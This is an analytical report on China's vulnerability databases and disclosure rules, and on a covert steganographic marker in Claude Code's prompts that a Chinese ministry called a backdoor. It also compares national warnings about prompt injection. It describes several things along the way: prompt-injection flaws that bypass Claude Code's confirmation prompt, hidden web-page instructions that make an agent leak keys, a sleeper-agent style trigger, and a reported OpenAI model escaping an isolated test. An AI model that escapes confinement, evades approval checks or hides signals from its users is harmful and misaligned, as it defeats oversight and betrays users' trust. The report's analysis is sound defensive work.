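China has three national vulnerability databases, and an intelligence service runs one of them. Chinese law requires many companies to report a flaw to the government within two days, often before a fix exists.

### Three databases with similar names

The databases are easy to confuse in English, and their Chinese names are a safer way to tell them apart. The abbreviations CNVD and CNNVD differ by one letter, and NVDB looks like the American NVD. *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, a 2017 study by the American security company Recorded Future, sometimes calls CNNVD "China's National Vulnerability Database", which is almost the English name of CNVD.

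*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, traces who runs each database and where its reports come from.

| | NVDB | CNVD | CNNVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese name | 网络安全威胁和漏洞信息共享平台 | 国家信息安全漏洞共享平台 | 国家信息安全漏洞库 |
| Operator | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | CNCERT, the national CERT | An office of the Ministry of State Security |
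| Legal task | Receives the reports that companies must make | Receives reports passed on by MIIT | Accepts voluntary reports |
| Other intake | Voluntary reports | Voluntary reports and three partner databases | Public sources and quotas for partner companies |
| Identifier | CSVD number | Such as CNVD-2024-45806 | Such as CNNVD-202508-287 |
| Audience | Other agencies and some registered users | The public, with early notice for partners | The public |

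As of 2023, NVDB did not publish individual flaws. Its five specialised databases covered general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology used by the government, connected vehicles and mobile apps. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number could log in, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time, so outsiders know little about how it works.

CNVD also does some of the work of a response team. In one week of November 2024 it collected 325 flaws and labelled 239 of them zero-days, flaws that have no fix when they become known. Its weekly report, *信息安全漏洞周报* (2024), also gives the number of incidents CNVD passed to banks, energy companies, telecoms operators and universities.

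CNNVD gets flaws from security companies it calls technical support units. There were 151 of them in 2023. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the units together must supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Outsiders cannot check the actual number because CNNVD's public entries do not credit the companies.

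### The 2021 rules

MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September, according to Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, still list them among China's main cybersecurity laws. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, summarise the duties of each group:

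- Companies that provide network products must verify and fix flaws in them, report the flaws to MIIT's platform within two days, and tell affected customers.
- Network operators, which run systems that other companies may have built, must verify and repair flaws. Duan and Xie list no two-day deadline for them.
- The rules encourage everyone else to tell the provider and to report to any of four state platforms. These are the three databases above and one that belongs to the Ministry of Public Security.

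A provider that refuses to comply, or whose failure has serious consequences, can face a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

The definition of a network product would include most chatbots and agents. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* quotes it as covering software that collects, stores, transmits or processes information "according to certain rules and procedures". The rules apply to providers within China, so an American company's Chinese subsidiary could be fined for failing to report a flaw, while American export controls restrict what it may share.

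Cary and Del Rosso interpret the duty more broadly, saying companies must also report flaws in products they merely use. One case offers some support for this reading. In late November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source library maintained by the Apache Software Foundation, not Alibaba, and told the foundation. A month later MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently for not reporting the flaw to the ministry promptly, according to the Atlantic Council. But Duan and Xie do not list losing a partnership among the penalties for providers, so the case is better evidence of what the ministry expects than of what the rules require.

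The rules also restrict publication. A finder must normally wait until the provider has dealt with the flaw. To publish sooner, the finder must assess the risk jointly with the provider and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, and the two ministries then control the release. Finders may not deliberately exaggerate a flaw's danger or publish tools made specifically for attacks, and they need police approval to publish during major national events. Some English summaries make the rules sound stricter. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* says they make it illegal to "collect, sell, or publish" information about flaws, but in Duan and Xie's version the rules ban these acts only when they are done unlawfully.

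These limits would make it risky to challenge a feature that its maker defends. OX Security publicly called MCP's handling of local commands a critical flaw, while Anthropic called it expected behaviour. A researcher in China who did the same might be accused of exaggerating, and if the maker never changed the feature, there would be no fix to wait for before publishing.

Finders also may not give undisclosed information about a flaw to anyone abroad except the product's provider. A researcher in China can report a flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI, but if OpenAI decides that it isn't a vulnerability, taking the dispute to a Root outside China would seem to break this rule. A foreign supplier's refusal could then stand until the flaw becomes public.

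### Where a report goes

MIIT must share the reports it receives with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT, which runs CNVD. CNVD distributes data to partner organisations, which are supposed to build it into the security services they sell. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners included the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau, the bureau that oversees CNNVD. Another partner was a company they describe as a known contractor for China's military. A report that a company must make to MIIT, an industry regulator, can therefore reach an intelligence agency through CNVD.

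The study shows that this route exists but does not trace any particular flaw through it. It cites a 2022 Microsoft report as evidence that state hackers benefit. Microsoft found Chinese groups using more zero-days and called the new rules a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that this evidence rests on less than a year of data. Hacking contests are another route, since a 2018 regulation requires entrants in Chinese contests to report their findings to the government first, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

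The system may also help defenders. Prompt patching is one aim of the 2019 draft of the rules, in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019). Cary and Del Rosso think security companies with access to the reports could detect attacks before a patch exists, though they could not confirm that companies have this access.

CNVD's figures raise doubts about whether reports reach the makers who could fix the flaws. It published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that MIIT was not passing reports to the makers. One foreign company told them it submitted its own flaws to the ministry's database and received no reports from other finders in return. However, their study also suggests that CNVD was waiting for patches, and the totals alone can't show which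 explanation is right.

### Delayed entries and changed dates

In a 2017 study, Recorded Future tested whether CNNVD held back flaws that Chinese intelligence could use. It compared publication dates for 17,940 flaws that appeared in both CNNVD and the NVD over two years. CNNVD was usually faster, taking an average of 13 days after public disclosure, while the NVD took 33. The analysts then found 268 flaws, about 1.5% of the total, that the NVD had published within six days but CNNVD had taken more than 28 days to publish.

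CNNVD published one Microsoft Office flaw 57 days after disclosure, and during that time a suspected Chinese hacking group was using it against financial analysts. The longest delay, 236 days, was for software from Shanghai Adups Technology that came pre-installed on Android phones and sent text messages, contacts and call histories to a server in China. CNNVD's entry described this hidden data-collection feature as an ordinary bug, saying only that a local attacker could read, write and delete files and gain extra privileges.

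Recorded Future concluded that the Ministry of State Security probably reviewed severe flaws for use in its own operations before letting CNNVD publish them. Part of the company's evidence was that severe flaws made up 43% of the 268 but only about a third of all flaws. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NVD published severe flaws faster than others. Selecting flaws that the NVD had published within six days would therefore favour severe ones even if CNNVD's delays were random.

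The study also examined 32 flaws exploited by malware linked to Chinese groups. The NVD published 31 of them first, but it did so within about a day of disclosure, and CNNVD published 30 of the 32 within six days. The NVD was also first to publish 11 of 13 flaws exploited by malware linked to the US National Security Agency. These results may mostly show that the NVD published important flaws quickly.

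Flaws that a maker announced together provide better evidence. Cisco disclosed a group of flaws on 5 April 2017, and CNNVD published the low-severity ones after 42 days and the rest after 148. Recorded Future found a similar order in groups of Microsoft and Linux flaws. Ordinary backlogs would not obviously produce that order, though three groups are a small sample.

Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*, published in March 2018, found that CNNVD had since changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 entries. The new dates were 57 days earlier on average, and roughly matched or preceded the NVD's. CNNVD had also changed the dates of 72 of another 75 delayed entries, from the autumn of 2017. The analysts found no changes in the entries they checked that had no unusual delays.

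Recorded Future treats this as tacit confirmation of the intelligence review. The pattern is strong evidence that CNNVD wanted to hide the delays, but an agency embarrassed by slow work might also have hidden them. The false dates could still hurt companies. A firm attacked through the Office flaw on 15 May 2017 would appear to have ignored a month-old CNNVD entry, although CNNVD did not publish it until June.

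It is unclear whether the delays continue. Cary and Del Rosso report that by 2023 every flaw CNNVD published could be matched to another public source, and that its monthly reports from before November 2017 had disappeared from its website. They believe the ministry still uses submitted flaws for hacking, but they infer this from what CNNVD demands of its support companies. VPN Central's *China’s CNVD CNNVD Databases Create Vulnerability Disclosure Gaps* summarises a more recent analysis by the security company Bitsight, which found that CNNVD largely mirrors CVE while CNVD publishes some flaws on its own schedule. Neither work repeats the 2017 test on newer entries, and if CNNVD now mostly copies public records, its publication dates would reveal little about flaws that companies submit privately.

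### Two Claude Code flaws in CNNVD

CNNVD handles routine flaws in foreign AI products much as the CVE Program does. Two of its entries, copied in James Brine's *CNNVD-202508-287 Information* (2025) and *CNNVD-202509-1508 Information* (2025), concern errors in how Claude Code interpreted commands. The second entry covers the same flaw as GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025), which is based on Anthropic's own advisory.

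| | CNNVD-202508-287 | CNNVD-202509-1508 | GitLab's advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | CVE-2025-54795 | CVE-2025-58764 | CVE-2025-58764 |
| Published | 5 August 2025 | 10 September 2025 | 10 September 2025 |
| Effect | Untrusted commands may run without confirmation | Untrusted commands may run | Attacker can bypass the confirmation prompt and run an untrusted command |
| Condition for attack | None given | None given | Untrusted content in the model's context window |
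| Class | Operating-system command injection | Code injection | Code injection |
| Affected versions | Before 1.0.20 | Before 1.0.105 | Before 1.0.105 |
| Severity | High | Medium | 9.8 (critical) |
| Patch | Link to the product's main page on GitHub | Link to the product's main page on GitHub | Version 1.0.105, installed automatically for most users |
| Finder | Not credited | Not credited | NVIDIA's AI Red Team |

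For the September flaw, the two sources agree on the date, cause, class and affected versions. CNNVD's entry doesn't mention the confirmation prompt or that an attacker must get hostile text into the model's input, so its readers can't tell that prompt injection is a likely method of attack.

The severity ratings are much further apart, and neither is convincing. The 9.8 score is based on the assumption that an attack needs no special conditions and no action by a user, which is hard to reconcile with the attacker having to plant text in a session. Changing both assumptions lowers the score to 7.5, which is still high. CNNVD's "medium" makes sense only if the attacker gains much less than full control of the machine, and the entry doesn't explain the rating. CNNVD also rated the August flaw "high", even though the two descriptions are nearly identical.

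Politics probably doesn't explain the September rating, since anyone trying to make an American product look dangerous would hardly choose a milder label than GitLab's. The Adups entry is a reason to be more cautious about how CNNVD treats Chinese products that collect data.

### China's AI vulnerability database

In April 2026 CNNVD launched a separate National AI Security Vulnerability Database (国家人工智能安全漏洞库), or AIVD, which is unrelated to the volunteer project AVID. It named its first support companies on 22 September. One was Venustech, which says it reports, verifies and analyses AI flaws for the database, in a statement republished by Sina (*启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位*, 2026). Another was 360, according to Sina Finance (*360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位*, 2026). The chief executive of 360 called software flaws "important strategic resources" in 2017 and said they should stay in China.

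Neither announcement explains what counts as an AI vulnerability. A flaw in an agent's approval step would presumably qualify, but it is unclear whether jailbreaks, false answers and undisclosed data collection would. Without a published classification scheme, outsiders can't tell whether CNNVD has answered the questions that divided the CVE Program's AI Working Group or has only listed AI flaws separately.

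Chinese AI companies also find flaws in other people's software. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, used its GLM-5.3 model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai's public disclosure ledger, *披露账本*, listed only 53 of these as public. Many of the published flaws have both a CVE ID and a CNNVD number, and some of the CNNVD numbers use a newer format, such as CNNVD-2026-18058465.

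The ledger does not show whether any Chinese agency knows about the other 2,383. Duan and Xie read the rules as encouraging, but not requiring, Z.ai to report flaws in products it does not provide. But after Alibaba's suspension, a Chinese company would have good reason to tell the ministry anyway.

### Entries and public warnings

Besides publishing database entries, Chinese authorities warn the public directly, as they did about Claude Code in July 2026. In August, the Ministry of State Security's *AI开始“自己做决定”，国家安全部发出安全提醒* (2026) described how an OpenAI model had escaped from an isolated test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It called closed-source models "black boxes" and advised people not to use foreign AI tools of unknown origin, enter personal details or give AI tools full access to their devices.

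That advice may be sensible, and a warning can help when there is no fixed version to install. But an agency can issue a warning without an identifier, a list of affected versions or evidence that outsiders can reproduce. Readers who doubt the Claude Code entries can compare them with Anthropic's advisories and test an old version of the program, while readers of a warning often have to rely on the agency's word. They also can't distinguish a warning from a database entry by the agency's name, because the Ministry of State Security runs CNNVD and also issues its own warnings.

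## The hidden marker in Claude Code and China's backdoor warning

On 8 July 2026 the NVDB, the vulnerability platform of China's industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The warning concerned a short piece of code that changed the punctuation of one sentence in the agent's system prompt. Outside developers had already published that code, so readers can compare the ministry's wording with what the program did.

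### How the marker worked

Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's server, api.anthropic.com. The ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting lets users send them to another address, usually a gateway, which is a server that passes requests on to a model and may also log them or limit spending. Anthropic documents this as an ordinary option for companies that use a proxy or gateway. People who buy access to Claude from unauthorised resellers use the same setting.

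A developer who writes under the name Thereallo took apart version 2.1.196. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published the code that put the current date into the system prompt. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's own address, the program wrote "Today's date is 2026-06-30." and added nothing. With any other address, it checked whether:

- the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two zones for mainland China
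- the gateway's name matched a hidden list of domains
- the gateway's name contained one of 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" or "zhipu", which refer to Chinese AI companies and their services

In a Chinese time zone, the hyphens in the date became slashes. The apostrophe in "Today's" depended on the gateway's name.

| Gateway's name | Character used as the apostrophe |
|---|---|
| No match | ' (ordinary apostrophe) |
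| On the domain list | ’ (right single quotation mark) |
| Contains a keyword | ʼ (modifier letter apostrophe) |
| Both | ʹ (modifier letter prime) |

Most people would not notice the difference on a screen, but a program can easily distinguish the characters. Hiding a message in something that looks innocent is called steganography.

The domain list had 147 entries, according to Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*. They included Baidu, Alibaba's internal domain and many services that appear to route or resell access to Claude. The first entry was "cn", so every address ending in .cn matched. Anthropic had scrambled both lists with an easily reversed encoding, so a search of the program for "baidu" would have found nothing.

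Four apostrophes and two date formats give eight possible sentences, or three bits of information. One of the eight is the ordinary sentence, so a company in Berlin whose gateway matched neither list sent the same text as a customer connected directly to Anthropic. The marker could therefore identify certain gateways but could not detect gateway use in general.

Three bits can sort users into eight groups but can't identify a person. The location signal was also crude. Schmalbach found that the code did not look up the computer's public internet address or check for a VPN, so a developer in Shanghai could avoid the slashes by changing the computer's time zone.

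### Who could read it

The marker travelled inside the request to whatever address the user had chosen, without opening a connection of its own, so the gateway's operator received it first. Anthropic received it only if the gateway forwarded the full prompt. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic and so could not say how many gateways did this.

Some programmers on the forum Hacker News asked why Anthropic would ever see a request if somebody pointed Claude Code at DeepSeek's server. One suggested answer was that a lab could collect its staff's requests at its own gateway, forward them to Claude and keep the answers as training data. If someone only wanted to use a DeepSeek model in Claude Code, the request would still have carried the marker, but Anthropic would never have received it.

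When a request did arrive through a gateway, Anthropic would see the gateway's network address and not the user's, so a reseller with servers in Singapore could hide customers in Shanghai. With the marker, Anthropic could detect those customers from the slashes in the date, unless the reseller corrected them.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what its servers did with this information or how long it kept the results. Security vendor Penligent's analysis, *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, considers it reasonable to infer that Anthropic read the marker, but finds no public evidence that every state led to some enforcement.

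### From release to removal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The experiment begins, according to an Anthropic engineer |
| 2 April | Anthropic releases version 2.1.91, the first with the marker |
| 30 June | Thereallo publishes the analysis |
| 1 July | Anthropic releases version 2.1.198, probably the first without the marker |
| 3 July | News breaks that Alibaba will ban Claude Code at work |
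| 8 July | The NVDB issues its warning |
| 9 July | The press carries Anthropic's reply |
| 10 July | Alibaba's ban takes effect |

Schmalbach compared successive releases and found an ordinary date sentence in 2.1.90 and the marker in 2.1.91. The April release date comes from The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, which credits the Reddit user LegitMichel777 with exposing the marker first. The engineer's "March" may refer to when work on the marker began.

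Reports differ on which release removed the marker. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* names 2.1.197 and says it came out early on 1 July. Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks software releases, dates 2.1.197 to the evening of 29 June, before Thereallo's analysis appeared (*Claude Code 2.1.197*, 2026), and 2.1.198 to 1 July (*Claude Code 2.1.198*, 2026). According to Penligent, the engineer said that the removal had been merged and should reach users in a release on 1 July, so 2.1.198 is more likely.

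It isn't certain, though. Schmalbach found that 2.1.196 was still the current release on 30 June, so 2.1.197 may have reached users later than its date suggests. The NVDB's list of affected versions also stops at 2.1.196, but the ministry may have relied on the work of the two developers, who had examined no later version. Anthropic's *v2.1.198* lists more than 30 changes but does not mention the marker. It is safer to treat 2.1.197 as affected.

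Alibaba told its staff that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and was now on a list of high-risk software, according to a memo quoted by Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*. Alibaba had a real reason for concern because the hidden list included its own domain, but it also had other reasons to drop the product. In June Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest attempt yet to copy Claude. Alibaba had not commented on the accusation, and a source told Reuters that the company faced legal risks if Anthropic caught it breaking its terms. Alibaba also sells a rival coding tool, Qoder, which Stan (2026), in *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*, lists as a likely beneficiary of the warning. By the time the ban began, the current version of Claude Code probably no longer contained the marker.

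### The warning compared with the code

The NVDB published its warning on its website and WeChat account. TechNews' *稱 Claude Code 藏後門，工信部公告建議中國使用者解除安裝* (2026) attributes it to the NVDB's database for general network products. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the NVDB said the software could "transmit sensitive information" to Anthropic without consent. Reuters reported that this information included geographic location and "identity-related identifiers".

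| Part of the warning | What the published code did | Does the code support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in monitoring | Classified the gateway and time zone, but did not collect files, commands or conversations | Partly |
| Location | Showed whether the computer was set to a mainland Chinese time zone, if the user had a custom gateway | Partly |
| Identity-related identifiers | Sorted users into eight groups | No |
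| Sends data to Anthropic | Sent it to the gateway, which might forward it | Only if the gateway forwards it |
| No consent | Gave no notice and offered no switch | Largely |
| Versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 | Was absent from 2.1.90 and present in 2.1.91 and 2.1.196 | Yes, though 2.1.197 may be affected too |
| Backdoor | Gave nobody access to the user's computer | Not in the usual sense |

The claim about identity is the hardest to support. Anthropic could connect a marker to the account that sent the request, but an account bought from a reseller may reveal little about the person using it. The code that Thereallo published also shows Claude Code adding the user's email address, where it has one, to the same part of the prompt. The NVDB may have had this in mind, but the address was written in plain text and was not part of the marker.

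The claim about consent is stronger, though Anthropic has a partial answer. Antiy, a Chinese security company, notes in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* that Anthropic's privacy policy lists time zones among the data it receives automatically. A commenter on Hacker News quoted another clause, which covers information about third-party services that people use with the product. A lawyer might read these clauses as covering the marker, but an ordinary user would not learn from them that a date could contain a hidden message about an employer's gateway.

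Anthropic replied that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026). This is a fair point about who may complain of losing access, but it doesn't address the complaint about consent or the effect on people outside China. In Schmalbach's reproduction, a computer set to Berlin time produced a marked sentence when it used the gateway proxyai.com.

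The NVDB told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the "backdoor code". This advice fits the accusation poorly, because the new version would come from the same maker. It treats the marker as a fixable problem, which describes the code more accurately than the word "backdoor" does.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to secrecy

The engineer, Thariq Shihipar, said the marker was meant to stop unauthorised resale and protect against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. He said Anthropic had been meaning to remove the marker because the company now had stronger defences, Belanger reported.

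Resellers offered subscriptions that normally cost $100 a month for as little as $12, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Belanger. Agentpedia recounts Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese labs made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says labs reach Claude through commercial proxy services because the company does not sell access in China. It also says that one lab, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A marker that shows which gateways these requests pass through could help Anthropic find such campaigns.

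Anthropic's defenders also have a good argument for secrecy. Thereallo suggested sending the same information in a plainly labelled, documented field, but a Hacker News commenter objected that a dishonest gateway could delete that field or fill it with something harmless. A signal hidden in an apostrophe would be harder to find, and some resellers would miss it.

Thereallo had already objected that a serious adversary could defeat the marker by changing the gateway's name or the time zone, or by altering the program. But the adversary would first have to know about the marker. Until then, the marker could still catch careless resellers for a few months, which may be all Anthropic expected of an experiment.

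Thereallo's claim that the feature "mostly punishes" normal developers with unusual setups is less convincing. A company gateway produced the ordinary sentence if it matched neither list and was used outside the Chinese time zones. Nobody has shown that a marked user received worse service or lost an account.

The remaining objection is about trust. People let Claude Code read their files and run commands, so they need to know what else it does. Penligent distinguishes between keeping server-side fraud checks confidential and hiding a signal in a program on the customer's computer. Customers expect an online service to check the requests it receives for fraud, but they are less likely to expect their own software to hide something from them in those requests.

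Anthropic could have disclosed that a marker existed without publishing the lists or explaining the apostrophe. Schmalbach suggests telling users that prompts may include information about routing. Anthropic already states in its documentation that a feature called Remote Control is unavailable when requests go to another host, such as a custom gateway. A similar sentence about abuse detection would have prompted some resellers to look for the marker, but it would also have let honest customers ask questions.

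Anthropic had recently conceded much of this in another case. On 11 June Willison (2026) quoted its apology for hidden safeguards in its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic called them "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should know what safeguards it has and why. Claude Code still contained the marker then, and Anthropic later removed it without mentioning it in the release notes. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reported on 7 July that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of what happened.

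### Backdoor, spyware, telemetry or covert marking

A backdoor is usually a concealed way around a product's access controls, such as a secret password or a hidden command that lets someone take over the machine. Penligent looked for these and other typical features, including persistent access and credential theft, and found no evidence of any in the marker.

Antiy prefers the term "backdoor risk" because a model could in principle be trained to treat marked users differently. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Claude Code's marker also put a hidden signal into a sentence about the date, and that signal could act as a similar trigger.

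Antiy acknowledges that the experiment does not show that Claude does this. Outsiders could look for it by giving Claude the same programming tasks with each of the eight sentences and comparing the results. Without such evidence, "backdoor risk" describes something Anthropic could build but nobody has found. Antiy says that it writes from the perspective of China's national security interests and that its assessment matches the authorities', but it rejects the harsher word "spyware" for lack of evidence.

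Spyware secretly collects information about people and sends it to somebody else. That definition literally covers the marker, since most users did not know about it. But "spyware" normally suggests a program that gathers messages, passwords or browsing habits, so a reader who saw the word in a headline would badly overestimate what Anthropic learned.

Telemetry is data that a program sends its maker about how it is working. The marker carried similar information, but Anthropic did not handle it as telemetry. The DISABLE_TELEMETRY setting turns off Claude Code's documented telemetry, but Penligent could not establish from public documentation whether it affected the marker. The functions Thereallo published do not check that setting, which suggests that Claude Code would still have sent marked prompts after an administrator turned telemetry off.

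"Covert marking" is the best description because it conveys both the secrecy and the small amount of information, without suggesting that Anthropic could get into anyone's computer. Schmalbach's term, "covert route fingerprinting", is nearly as good, but "fingerprinting" suggests something unique to one person or machine.

### Would the marker qualify for a CVE ID?

The marker probably wasn't a vulnerability under the narrow reading of the CVE definition, because an outside attacker gained nothing useful from it. The covert channel through Hugging Face's download counts, which did get a CVE ID, was different because an attacker could use it to take data out of a Claude Code session.

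The case is better under the broader reading, where breaking an implicit security policy is enough. Many users would assume that a coding tool does not hide information about their network in its prompts. A company that had turned telemetry off had even more reason to assume this.

Rule 4.1.1 does not decide whether the marker was a vulnerability. If Anthropic had called it one, other CNAs should have agreed. *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead called the marker an anti-abuse experiment and denied that it was a backdoor. Removing a feature does not amount to admitting that it was a vulnerability, since makers drop features for many reasons.

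The most useful rule is 4.1.3, on defaults that cause undocumented or surprising security behaviour. The marker was undocumented, it surprised people, and nobody had chosen to turn it on. Anthropic could reply that the marker ran only after a user had changed the server address, and that CNAs should make an exception when an authorised user makes a well-documented change. But the instructions for changing the address did not mention the marker, so users who followed them had not agreed to be marked. It is less clear whether three bits about a gateway and a time zone count as "security behaviour" at all.

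People who call the marker a backdoor would find little support for an ID in the rules on malicious code. Rule 4.1.7 excludes general-purpose malicious code, so proving that Claude Code was simply spyware would have weakened the case for an ID. Rule 4.1.8 allows an ID for a legitimate product that somebody has modified to make it malicious. Anthropic did add the marker to an existing product, but it was changing its own software, and even Thereallo called the result "not a malicious feature".

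Two weakness classes could apply. CWE-912, hidden functionality, covers undocumented functions that users could not easily discover, and it fits the marker almost exactly. CWE-359 covers exposing private personal information to people who lack permission to see it. It fits less well, because a time zone is only a rough clue to a person's location and a gateway's name often describes a company. Choosing a class would not settle whether there was a vulnerability, since a hidden function can be harmless.

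A severity score would be even less informative. CVSS 3.1 would give the marker 5.3, a medium score, if a CNA decided that it caused a small loss of confidentiality and that no special conditions were needed, but 0 if the CNA saw no loss of confidentiality. CVSS is also designed for an attacker who needs some level of access, whereas here the maker itself put the code on the computer.

The main argument against a record is that it would be hard to decide which similar cases to exclude. Much commercial software sends its maker information that few customers know about, and if each instance got a CVE ID, administrators would have to sort through privacy complaints to find the flaws that let attackers in. A consumer protection or data protection authority, unlike a CNA, can ask what Anthropic did with the marker and order it to change its practice.

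The argument for a CVE Record is practical. The marker had a known first version, a reproducible trigger and a fix, which is more than many prompt-injection records include. A company that keeps its developers on an approved older version would not learn about the marker from Anthropic's release notes, but its scanner could find it through a CVE Record. The record could also include a warning against going back to 2.1.90, which has the Hugging Face flaw.

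On balance, a record would have been justified if it described an undocumented marker in requests sent through custom gateways and avoided the words "backdoor" and "spyware". The rule for doubtful cases also favours an ID, and Anthropic could have had the record tagged as Disputed. Refusing an ID would also have been within the rules, because the harm was slight and there was no attacker.

Press coverage of the warning does not mention a CVE, CNVD or CNNVD identifier for the marker. Agentpedia describes a public GitHub complaint, number 72518, that the marker was unacceptable without disclosure and consent, but does not mention any request for a CVE ID. An identifier could exist unnoticed, particularly at the NVDB, which did not publish individual flaws as of 2023. Anyone can still request a CVE ID for the marker.

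The OECD's AI incident monitor did list the case, under the title *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary describes the marker reasonably well, but the explanation of why the case counts as an incident refers to a boss who used AI projections to make workplace decisions, which has nothing to do with the marker.

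## National warnings about AI products and the influence of politics

Governments often warn the public about AI products without using a vulnerability database. Some of these warnings describe a flaw that anyone can test, while others mainly concern which government could obtain users' data. Political influence is easiest to spot by starting with warnings that contain no accusations.

### Guidance that names no rival

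Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued a formal warning in July 2023 about prompt injection through web pages and documents. The English version, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), calls the problem an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. BSI knew of no reliable safeguard that did not significantly limit what the application could do, it-sa 365 (2023) reported. A later BSI guide recommends filters and more secure prompts, which can make attacks harder or limit the damage, according to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*.

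The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached much the same view in December 2025. David C, one of its technical directors, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix.

David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He recommends limiting what the application can do. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should have only the stranger's privileges. He also advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and developers to consider not using a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk.

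Both agencies therefore treat prompt injection as a lasting property of language models rather than a bug that can be patched. BSI limits its claim to "the current technology", so it doesn't rule out a future design without the problem. CNAs usually record these flaws as missing checks in the program around the model, which is consistent with both agencies' views. But if every language model has this weakness, a government that criticizes one country's products for it should show that they are more vulnerable than others.

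### CNCERT on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and has broad access to its files. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that on 10 March 2026 China's national CERT, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile" and that an attacker who found a way in could easily take full control. CNCERT also warned that several flaws in OpenClaw were already public and that instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent reveal the user's system keys. It advised users to tighten network controls, check where plugins came from and install patches.

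Western Australia's government security centre had published its own notice a day earlier. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists six CVE IDs, a severity score of 9.3 and the affected versions (all those before 2026.1.29). An administrator can check a computer against that list more easily than against a general warning about weak defaults. But someone who installed version 2026.1.29 would still have had other flaws. GCVE (2026) lists one, CVE-2026-32046, in which OpenClaw ran a browser without its usual sandbox until version 2026.2.21. CNCERT's advice on settings and plugins complements WASOC's list because it remains useful after each update.

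### Two warnings about DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a chatbot and a service for developers, and publishes its models for anyone to download. On 9 July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, rated the threat from DeepSeek's products as "High". NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) requires operators of important national systems to use that rating in their own risk assessments. The government then banned the products in state administration, according to Associated Press' *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

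Much of NÚKIB's case concerns the Chinese state. DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China, where the law requires every organisation to support intelligence work. NÚKIB also cites China's two-day rule for reporting flaws, and a hacking group linked to China's Ministry of State Security that had been attacking a Czech foreign ministry network since 2022. Other evidence is much weaker, such as the founder's attendance at a symposium hosted by China's premier, which NÚKIB counts as a sign of deeper ties to the government.

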